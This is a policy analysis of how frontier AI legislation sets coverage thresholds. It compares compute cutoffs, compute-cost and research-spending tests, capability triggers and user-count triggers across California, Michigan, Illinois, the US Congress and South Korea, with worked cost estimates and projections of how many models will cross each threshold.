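Reinforcement learning also weakens the cutoff, because SB 53 counts its operations but they may produce far more capability than the same number used for pretraining. Transformer reports that for a time, training models to reason brought comparable gains "for a tiny fraction of the cost". That advantage was already shrinking when the article appeared in 2025, because developers' spending on reinforcement learning was approaching their spending on pretraining. As this spending grows, a cutoff that counts reinforcement learning covers more of the models that depend on it.

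The total does not include run-time compute, which is the computing a model uses when it answers a question. A reasoning model does better when it can use more of it. No developer could report the figure before release, because it depends on how many people use the model and how long they let it work. If the model is open-weight, anyone with enough chips can increase the amount.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these developments threaten the whole basis of compute-based laws. When larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, a regulator could predict roughly what a new model would do from its inputs, and had to watch only the few companies that could afford the chips. If progress comes from reasoning, more companies can take part and the regulator loses its advance warning. Caputo adds that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used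 for its training" would cover the new sources of capability only on a very broad reading.

Later evidence supports much of this. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before (0.69 units a year against 0.35), and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the faster trend began some months before reasoning models appeared, so they can't be the only cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes run-time methods as a way to improve models after training with less reliance on larger training runs.

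Caputo wrote when many people thought pretraining had reached its limit, and that part of the argument now looks weaker. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. This suggests that developers were short of hardware and might return to larger runs once they had more. In July 2026, however, Epoch still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, though developers now disclose so little about training that larger runs could easily have gone unnoticed.

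### More models above the line

Growing budgets have the opposite effect and push more models over a fixed cutoff. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm doesn't name the analysts, but its numbers match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) and almost certainly come from there.

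Epoch projected the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run, which together imply growth of 4.6 times a year. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would pass each cutoff. The central forecast is 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, close to the 239 that Sexton quotes. By 2030, 10^26 would be an average amount of compute for a notable model.

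If investment levels off, Epoch expects about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more companies, it expects 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Epoch counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would apply to more.

Epoch AI also lists actual models, which allows a rough check. In mid-2025 the list had 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. Another eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate and might also have passed that level. The list is too old to test the forecast for 2027. Crowell & Moring's "handful" in July 2026 would suggest slower growth than Epoch's central forecast, but the firm doesn't say who made the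 count.

Counting models also overstates the regulatory burden, because a coverage threshold applies to developers rather than to individual models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve companies, and OpenAI made eight of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast from the research organisation GovAI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even 306 models might come from only a few dozen firms, though neither forecast estimates the number of developers.

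Both changes happen at once, so a cutoff of 10^26 operations can become too low to single out the leading developers and too high to cover every model with a given dangerous capability.

### Why the largest developers may still reach new dangers first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown respond to the worry that models below the cutoff will become more capable by arguing that better methods help large developers too. A company with a hundred times as much compute as its rival can apply the same improvement to a much larger training run, so it should stay ahead, and new dangers should still tend to appear in its models first.

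Suppose a leader trains with 5 × 10^26 operations and a follower with 5 × 10^24, and efficiency improves sixfold in a year. With the same compute, the leader's next run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^27 operations at today's efficiency, and the follower's to 3 × 10^25. The follower would still be a hundred times behind. Without more compute, it would need about 31 months at that rate to reach the leader's starting point. It would need 50 months if efficiency tripled each year, and about 20 if it improved sixteenfold.

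Some research suggests that large developers gain even more than this. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at scale, g is higher for the leaders than for everyone else. However, the experiments used far less compute than any commercial model, so the result may not hold for runs of 10^26 operations.

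The argument supports a law meant to cover whoever leads the field. If the leaders are above 10^26, efficiency gains elsewhere don't stop the law from reaching them. The argument gives much weaker support to a law meant to cover every developer whose models reach a fixed level of danger, since the follower in the example still reaches that level with compute below the cutoff. Such a law does provide a warning, because the leader has to test for the danger and publish what it will do about it. The legislature then has until the follower catches up to lower the cutoff.

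That period may be much shorter than the example suggests. DeepSeek took less than three months to match Grok 4's score. The argument also assumes that the developers with the most compute have the best models, which was only loosely true in 2025. Transformer reports that Grok 4 wasn't much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. SB 53 helps a little because it covers anyone who "has trained" a model above the cutoff, so a company that crosses it once remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller and better.

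### Ways to keep a cutoff current

Toner and Fist think it is more feasible to regulate a moving frontier than a fixed level of risk. They distinguish a "thin" frontier, which contains only models of unprecedented scale or capability, from a "thicker" one that also includes models slightly behind. In either case, they would let a regulator update the criteria regularly.

**Periodic review** is the most common method. It lets officials consider new evidence, but it can easily be too slow. California's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. At g = 6, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about tenfold in that time, and the legislature would still have to pass a bill to change the threshold. Letting an agency change the number itself, as Massachusetts's SD 1909 does, avoids the wait for legislation. It also matters whether the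 agency can raise the threshold, lower it or both. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds, for example, could help a law keep its focus on the leading developers, but it couldn't help the law cover developers who reach a dangerous capability with less compute.

Indexing would remove the delay by writing the change into the statute. To follow a fixed capability, the cutoff would fall by a factor of g each year. Three years after starting at 10^26, it would be 3.7 × 10^24 at g = 3 and 2.4 × 10^22 at g = 16. These cutoffs are about 150 times apart, so the law's scope would depend heavily on a number that researchers can't agree on. Indexing the cutoff to the leading developers' training compute is easier, because estimates of its growth agree fairly well on about fivefold a year. At that rate, the cutoff would reach 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. If the leaders' training compute then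 stopped growing, as pretraining compute seems to have done in 2025, the law would cover nobody.

**A lower cutoff** is simpler, but it only delays the problem. By the formula, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 gains 25 months at g = 3 and 10 months at g = 16. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. To keep detecting a given capability, inspectors must monitor a growing share of the world's compute or start with a large one. A low cutoff also covers more harmless models, which is one reason that 10^25 is disputed in Congress too. A revenue test reduces this problem by exempting small firms. Several of the twelve companies on Epoch's list are giants such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, for which publishing a safety framework would be a minor expense. But the revenue test would also exempt a small firm that reached the dangerous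 capability cheaply, so the lower cutoff would miss the case where efficiency gains matter most.

**A relative cutoff** would rise with the largest training run and wouldn't need an estimate of g. For example, a law could cover any model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. In Epoch's central forecast, about 11 new models would meet that test in 2030. However, a single unusually large run would raise the cutoff for every developer. With Grok 4 as the largest run at 5 × 10^26, the cutoff in mid-2025 would have been 5 × 10^25, just below Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 and well above its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A run of 10^27 would have raised the cutoff to 10^26 and exempted GPT-4.5.

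A law could instead cover **the top N developers**, such as the ten with the largest training runs. The number of regulated firms would then stay the same however fast efficiency or budgets grew, which suits a legislature that wants to cover the leading developers and has limited staff to enforce the law. But a firm could drop off the list because a competitor overtook it, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. A firm starting a training run also couldn't be sure whether the law would apply, since that would depend on its competitors' unpublished plans. Someone would have to collect compute figures to rank the developers, so the law would need a second, lower threshold to decide which developers must report.

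## Compute-cost tests and firm-spending tests, 2025

Some legislators have tried to avoid counting operations by using the cost of the computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that critics of California's SB 1047 expected its cutoff of 10^26 operations to cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. An amendment therefore added, as a backstop, the condition that the computing had cost at least $100 million.

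In 2025, bills in Michigan and Illinois dropped the test based on the number of computing operations and kept only the one based on compute cost. Other proposals that year based their tests on a firm's total AI spending, regardless of how it divided the money among its models.

### Michigan: two dollar figures, both required

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's bill on 24 June 2025. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) applies to a "large developer", meaning a person that has developed both of the following:

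- a foundation model whose computing cost at least $5 million;
- within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models whose computing cost at least $100 million in total.

Both figures use the prevailing US market price of cloud computing at the time the developer used the computing power. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

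The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a summary for Michigan legislators, confirms that a developer must meet both conditions. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* joins them with "or", which would require anyone who had trained a single $5 million model to comply.

As written, the $5 million condition has little effect. A developer that meets the $100 million condition can fail the $5 million one only if it trains more than 20 models in a year, each costing less than $5 million. The condition is presumably meant to exclude firms that train dozens of small models, none near the frontier.

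The yearly total matters more because it extends the bill to some developers whose training runs each fall below a per-model cutoff. A developer that trains four models a year at $30 million each would exceed the yearly threshold, although none of the four would meet a $100 million single-model test.

The words "has developed" in the Michigan bill mean that a company has no duties until it finishes a model. A start-up halfway through its first training run, at a planned cost of $200 million, would have none yet, whereas California's SB 53 would cover it from the start of training. A company could also leave the Michigan bill's scope by finishing no large model for a year. The bill also doesn't specify which computing counts.

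A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report on its risk assessments every 90 days, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. These duties are heavier than California's, so covering a harmless developer by mistake would burden it more.

In July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that the bill had support from both parties but poor prospects. The House Judiciary Committee approved it without changes on 10 September, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The House then sent it to one committee after another. The latest action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) is a referral to the Committee on Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026, more than two months after the bill's duties would have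 begun.

### Illinois: when to set the price

Michigan's test closely resembles one from Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech filed House Bill 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2025. As filed, the bill covered anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with computing that cost $100 million or more at prevailing cloud prices.

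That version didn't specify which date's chip prices to use. Suppose a model took 50 million chip-hours when a chip rented for $2 an hour, for a total of $100 million. If the rent later fell to $1, the developer could argue that it now had a $50 million model and no longer had to comply.

In March, Didech replaced the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) has the same $5 million and $100 million conditions as Michigan's later bill, but it prices the computing for the $5 million model when training starts and for the $100 million total when the developer uses it. Pricing at the start gives a developer certainty because rental prices can't change the result partway through a run. Pricing at the time of use better reflects what the computing was worth, but a developer near $100 million has to guess how rental prices will change.

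Both Illinois versions and the Michigan bill calculate computing costs at market prices, regardless of what the developer paid. This stops a company that owns its chips from reporting only its electricity bill, and it counts computing that a start-up received as free cloud credits. There is some room for argument because none of the three texts specifies which market price is the "prevailing" one, and a customer who signs a three-year contract usually pays much less per hour than one who rents by the day.

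A House committee approved the amended bill 7 to 4 on 20 March 2025, and it went back to the Rules Committee on 11 April. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) lists only one later event, the addition of a co-sponsor in January 2026.

### Converting dollars into operations

To compare these bills with a cutoff of 10^26 operations, it helps to work out how much computing the money buys. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that many developers use. Suppose that it rents for $2 an hour and that the developer achieves 40% of its full speed. In an hour, one chip then performs:

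0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations

For $5 million, a developer could rent 2.5 million chip-hours and perform about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. For $100 million, it could rent 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 chips for about seven months, and perform 7.1 × 10^25 operations. Michigan's $100 million would therefore buy less computing than California's cutoff, and its $5 million would buy about a third of the EU's cutoff.

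These results depend heavily on the assumed rental price and speed of the chips. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, twice what Heim and Koessler estimated from a lower rent. The developer in the earlier worked example, whose main run took 7.2 × 10^25 operations, would have spent about $101 million at the higher price, enough to meet Michigan's test, and $50 million at the lower one, which might not be enough. Training with 8-bit numbers can roughly double a chip's speed, which would further reduce the cost of each operation.

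DeepSeek-V3 shows the same sensitivity at the lower figure, $5 million. At $2 an hour and 40% of full speed, its 3.3 × 10^24 operations would cost $4.6 million. DeepSeek itself put the cost somewhat higher, at less than $6 million.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

As hardware improves, developers can use more computing without crossing a fixed dollar threshold. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, $100 million will buy 2.8 × 10^26 operations after four years. A developer could then use almost three times as much computing as California's cutoff without spending more than $100 million.

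The effect on a law that uses both measures depends on whether it joins them with "and" or "or". Massachusetts's SD 1909 covers a new model only if it exceeds both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Illinois's 2026 Senate Bill 3444 covers a model that exceeds either. The table shows how many operations a developer could use before each kind of test applied, starting from $2 an hour and 40% of full speed.

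| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective cutoff with "and" | Effective cutoff with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 4 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 | $18 million | 5.7 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

If a test joins the compute and dollar conditions with "and", the dollar condition begins to set the cutoff within about a year, and the cutoff then rises as hardware improves. If it joins them with "or", the cutoff can never rise above 10^26 operations, however cheap computing becomes, and the dollar condition matters only while chips are expensive. For example, if a shortage pushed chip rents up to $3 an hour, $100 million would buy 4.7 × 10^25 operations, and the "or" test would start to apply at that level.

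A rising cutoff helps a law track the leading developers, but this one probably rises too slowly. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run will use 4.6 times as much compute each year. At that rate, and with hardware improving as in the table, the run's cost would still more than triple every year. More and more developers would therefore pass $100 million, though fewer than would pass 10^26 operations.

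Adjusting the dollar figure for inflation, as SD 1909 does, raises the cutoff slightly further, because consumer prices usually rise while computing gets cheaper. A legislature could instead lower the figure as the price of computing falls, but this would be equivalent to setting a fixed number of operations, which the law could state directly.

### Illinois SB 3444: a threshold that developers might want to pass

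Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Its coverage threshold determines which developers can qualify for protection from liability. A developer of a frontier model would not be liable for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if it had published a safety framework and a transparency report and followed the framework before release. It would lose this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill doesn't require any developer to publish either document.

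A developer just below the cutoff in SB 53 has reason to keep its compute count low, but under SB 3444 it would have reason to count as much as it can, because a model that falls below both of that bill's thresholds earns no protection. SB 3444 doesn't define "compute cost", so a developer could add abandoned runs and synthetic data until the total passed $100 million, then publish a framework and claim the shield. A firm that became efficient enough to train an equally dangerous model for $20 million would lose its protection.

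SB 3444's $100 million threshold would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to a Wired article quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). In the same article, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said the bill had a slim chance of passing and that 90% of people in the group's Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill while Anthropic supported a rival, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

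### The case for covering firms

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI law should choose whom to cover by the characteristics of the firm. They think all these bills, like the compute cutoffs before them, use the wrong basis for that choice. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science policy office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

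A weakness in compute thresholds had appeared within weeks of the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

They also expect training compute to become harder to define. Besides the familiar disputes over synthetic data and failed runs, they describe a model that keeps learning while people use it. If all of that computing counted toward the cutoff, almost any popular model would eventually pass it. In another example, a developer uses a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the cutoff. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model is covered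 because a covered model helped design it, and each state might decide differently.

Their other argument concerns dangers that don't come from a single model. They give these examples:

- A foreign government steals a secret training method that the developer failed to protect, and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- An employee whom the developer didn't vet properly sabotages its internal safety systems.
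- A developer runs hundreds of small models together as one system, and the system is more dangerous than any of them alone.
- A developer keeps two models, an autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the danger comes from combining them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them. American regulators usually approve drugs one at a time, since nothing the manufacturer does makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

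Firm-level duties would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their existing models, so a duty to publish a report with each new model requires a definition of "new" that will soon be out of date. A firm could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using. Michigan's bill already takes this approach, requiring a report every 90 days that assesses whichever of the developer's models would pose the greatest risk without safeguards, even if the developer hasn't released it.

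The stolen training method and the unvetted employee are good reasons for a law's duties to extend to the whole firm, but they don't show that the coverage threshold must be based on a property of the firm. A law can use a compute cutoff to decide which developers it covers and then regulate their security and internal use of AI, as SB 53 does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the benefits they want and could be a sensible intermediate step. The o1-mini example is a stronger argument for changing the threshold, because a developer that made only models of that size would escape a compute cutoff altogether.

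### A billion dollars of research

The paper includes sample wording for a spending test. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research is covered if it is meant to produce a broadly capable model with adaptability or reasoning comparable to or better than a typical human's. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the wording illustrative. They would also consider a different amount, a test of spending on compute alone, or a combination of the two.

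Unlike Michigan's bill, the law applies before a developer finishes its first large training run, because it includes the words "plans to spend." A spending test also covers a laboratory that spends billions on research before it has anything to sell. A revenue test would exempt that laboratory, even if its unreleased models were the most capable in the world.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending cutoff to need fewer updates than a compute cutoff because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training can also understand company budgets more easily than training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, so a regulator could concentrate on those firms.

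They point to existing law in response to the worry that a firm might divide its research budget among several companies. Courts can hold owners responsible for a sham company, for example, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as a group. They also expect an attempt at evasion to be obvious because there are so few developers at the frontier.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier. They reply that the leading firms would still need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer". Separate rules might work if only a few firms behind the frontier had the capabilities. Otherwise, they consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, which they think would threaten personal liberty, and investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

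Anthropic made a similar proposal the same month in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. The company said that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. It said these figures came from internal discussions and invited start-ups to comment.

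Capital spending is the oddest item on that list, because a company that builds data centres and rents them all out could easily spend $1 billion a year without training a model. The figure would make sense only alongside a test of what the company itself had trained.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a more precise test the following June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. The new version drops capital spending and raises the revenue threshold fivefold, while its compute cutoff is a tenth of California's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the law treats its competitors, so legislators shouldn't treat its figures as neutral. Still, the proposal handles o1-mini better than SB 53 does, because the lower compute cutoff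 reaches smaller models while the revenue and spending conditions exclude small firms.

### Efficiency gains and the cheap follower

If a law aims to cover the leading developers, a spending test still works well as AI development becomes more efficient. A leading company can put the savings into a better model, so its research budget needn't fall. The test also counts salaries and failed experiments, so a developer can't avoid coverage by making its final training run unusually cheap.

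It works badly for a law that aims to cover everyone whose models reach a fixed level of danger. The cost of such a model falls for two reasons at once, since each year it takes fewer operations and each operation costs less. With the efficiency formula from the previous section and hardware that doubles in value every two years, the cost after t years is:

today's cost / (g × 1.41)^t

At g = 3, a capability that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $5.6 million in two years. At g = 10, it would cost about $500,000. A test that covers firms spending $1 billion on research would still not cover a small firm that built a model with that capability at either price, however dangerous the model was.

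Four imaginary developers show how the tests differ:

- **The leader** trains one model with 5 × 10^26 operations, spends $5 billion a year on AI research and earns $3 billion from AI.
- **The efficient giant** trains one model with 6 × 10^25 operations, spends $2 billion and earns $600 million.
- **The prolific mid-sized firm** trains four models in a year with 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, spends $400 million and earns $200 million.
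- **The cheap follower** trains one model with 5 × 10^24 operations, spends $50 million and earns $10 million.

At $140 million per 10^26 operations, the computing would cost them about $700 million, $84 million, $140 million and $7 million.

| Developer | More than 10^26 operations | Michigan HB 4668 | Illinois SB 3444 | $1 billion of AI research | Anthropic's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
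| Leader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient giant | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prolific mid-sized firm | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cheap follower | No | No | No | No | No |

A spending test can cover the efficient giant, which could have some of the best models in the world without ever reaching a compute cutoff. Only Michigan's yearly-total test covers the mid-sized firm, and none of the tests covers the follower.

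MIRS described a version of Michigan's test with "or" between its two figures. That version would cover the follower because its model cost more than $5 million, but at g = 3 the same model would cost less than that about three months later. It would also cover every other developer that trained a $5 million model, most of them presumably harmless. In a 2026 document, Anthropic suggests that legislators may eventually need to add a capability threshold.

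### What counts as AI research spending

A spending test is simple to apply to a company that only develops AI, because nearly all its research spending counts. It is much harder to apply to a conglomerate that also sells phones, advertising or cars. Listed American companies report their total research and development expense, but accounting rules don't require them to say how much of it they spent on AI. Many private companies publish no accounts at all.

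The sample definition in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers work whose intended or foreseeable aim is a broadly capable model, so it should leave out a program that only ranks advertisements or steers a car. But one team may write training software for all three, and the company would have to decide how to divide the team's salaries among them. A company that wanted to stay below $1 billion could describe much of its general research as work on particular products.

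Chips cause a larger problem. Suppose a conglomerate spends $400 million a year on the salaries of its general AI researchers. It also buys 100,000 chips for $3 billion, expects them to last five years, and uses them half the time to train general models and half the time to serve customers. Leaving electricity aside, it could calculate its research spending in at least three ways:

| Method | Cost of training chips in the first year | Total with salaries | Above $1 billion? |
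|---|---|---|---|
| Half the purchase price | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion | Yes |
| Half of one year's depreciation (a fifth of the price) | $300 million | $700 million | No |
| Market rent at $2 an hour for half the year's hours | $876 million | $1.28 billion | Yes |

The purchase-price method is also unstable. If the company bought no chips the next year, its total would fall to $400 million, even if it did just as much training. Depreciation is steadier but understates the computing's market value. The sample definition uses the word "spent" without specifying which method applies.

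Michigan's market-price rule would be the best of the three for this purpose. It produces the same figure whether a company owns its chips or rents them, and an auditor could check that figure against the company's records of chip use. A test of compute spending alone, an alternative Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, would also avoid the need to divide salaries. It would still require rules for separating training from serving customers, and for deciding whether a cloud company that gives a start-up free computing in return for shares has spent money on research.

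These choices matter for a carmaker or a bank that is starting to train its own models, and for a legislature that sets several spending tiers, as in the FRONTIER Act. They make no difference to a company that spends many billions on general AI, since it will be above the threshold by any method. A gross revenue test avoids the allocation. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would make allocation necessary again because it counts only revenue derived from AI. A search company, for example, would have to estimate how much of its advertising income comes from the model that writes its answers.

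## Triggers based on capability or number of users, 2025 to 2026

Cost and spending tests miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A capability trigger would cover that firm because it depends on what the model can do. A trigger based on user numbers also doesn't depend on training cost, but the number of people a model reaches is a poor indicator of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

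### How a capability trigger would work

To base a trigger on capability, a legislature would first have to choose a test. The test could measure a dangerous ability directly, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or finding unknown flaws in common software. Only specialists can design such tests, and publishing the questions would help both attackers and anyone trying to cheat. A general score, such as an average over many public benchmarks, costs less and is easier for outsiders to check. But it measures danger only indirectly, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at virology.

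The developer is the obvious tester because it has the model before release, including the version without safeguards. But it also has an interest in a low capability score. A government institute doesn't have that interest, but it would need access to unreleased models. If the institute tested only the public version, the model's refusals could hide its capabilities.

A model's score can change after pretraining, reinforcement learning and each major update, so one test isn't enough. The law would also have to specify the test conditions, since a reasoning model might cross the threshold with an hour for each question but not with a minute.

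Under a pure capability trigger, a developer that finishes training in June and gets its test results at the end of August has no duties in between, although thieves could already steal the model and the developer's own staff may be using it. A law could require tests during training. It could also treat every developer above a modest compute threshold as covered until test results show otherwise, much as the EU does above 10^25 operations.

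This timing is especially awkward for a law about safety frameworks. A framework is partly a plan for testing, so the developer should write it before the tests begin. A trigger based on capability alone would not require the framework until after those tests.

### The circularity problem

Under a capability-based trigger, a developer must run dangerous-capability tests to learn whether it is required to run them. A developer that never tests has no result above the threshold, so the requirement never applies to it.

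The largest developers test their models anyway, so this matters most for the small firms that a capability trigger is supposed to add to a bill's coverage. A firm with twenty employees that has distilled a strong model may not employ any biologists. It would save money and avoid legal duties by not testing the model.

A legislature could avoid this circularity by requiring a standard screening test from everyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than, say, 10^24 operations. This would still be a compute cutoff, though a low one that imposes a light duty. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in two years, and capable models will then start to fall below the screening cutoff too.

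A regulator could instead test models itself and notify the developers of those that exceed the threshold. With enough staff, this would work for public models, but it wouldn't find unreleased ones. Alternatively, a bill could cover any developer that knows, or should know, that its model exceeds the threshold. Developers advertise their benchmark scores, so a firm that claims to match a covered competitor could hardly claim it didn't know. Courts would have to settle the less obvious cases.

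### H.R. 8094: any one of four grounds

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 8094 on 26 March 2026. The official text, U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), covers companies and nonprofits that offer the use of a foundation model, or services based on one, if the model meets any of these conditions:

- It performs highly, or someone could easily modify it to perform highly, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the national economy, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety.
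- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through other companies' products.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month, a ground that suits open models.
- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The performance ground is a capability trigger. Because meeting any one ground is enough, it could cover a dangerous model that cost very little to train. But it doesn't specify what score a model must reach, who must test it or when.

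Alston & Bird, a law firm, summarises this ground as covering a model that poses significant risks. The bill's wording is broader because it requires only the model's tasks to be risky. A model that is good at assessing loan applications might qualify, since lending decisions can threaten both consumers and civil rights. The bill's definition of a foundation model starts at roughly a billion parameters. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or one 17,000th of the bill's compute threshold. This ground could add a handful of developers or a great many, depending on how officials read "high levels of performance".

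A clause lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, revise the figures for users, downloads and compute by regulation. The clause doesn't clearly let the FTC set a score for the performance ground, because it only allows the FTC to update a "number of monthly output instances" there, and that ground contains no such number. The phrase is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

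The FTC would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the act covers it before taking enforcement action. This reduces the circularity problem, since a small developer wouldn't face a penalty without warning. The FTC would still need a way to find out what the developer's model can do.

Covered developers would disclose the sources, size and composition of their training data, the model's intended uses and known limitations, and the computing power used to train and run it. They would also report the model's results on standard benchmarks and its precautions with risky questions in twelve areas, including medicine, biological weapons, elections and hiring. They would give some of this information only to the FTC.

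Those disclosures describe a model as it is, while a safety framework like California's also commits the developer to future action. H.R. 8094 overlaps with such a framework in requiring developers to describe how they monitor and respond to incidents. But it doesn't require them to set danger levels or follow a plan, so a developer could report an alarming test result, change nothing, and still comply.

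Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of letting the FTC write the rules. LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists no actions on the bill beyond its introduction and its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the same day.

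### South Korea: three conditions at once

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires developers of the most advanced systems to assess and reduce risks and to prepare for accidents. These duties apply only to systems that meet all three of the decree's conditions, 김 (2026) explains in the ZDNet Korea news article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. A system must have taken at least 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

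The Korean decree covers only systems that meet all its conditions, so the technology and impact conditions can exclude systems above 10^26 operations but can't add a dangerous system that took less compute. As algorithms become more efficient, the test can therefore miss dangerous systems just as easily as a plain compute cutoff, even though it refers to risk.

The impact condition also brings back the circularity problem. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that developers must send their safety documents to the science ministry within three months of determining whether a system meets the criteria. A developer can therefore delay the deadline by delaying the determination.

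The government seems to have expected the test to cover no one at first. While the decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard, though the government expected some to. When the act took effect, Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* carried a news report that the government still believed no current model qualified. That belief is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which are both well above the cutoff. Officials may not have accepted outside estimates, or may have thought those models failed another condition.

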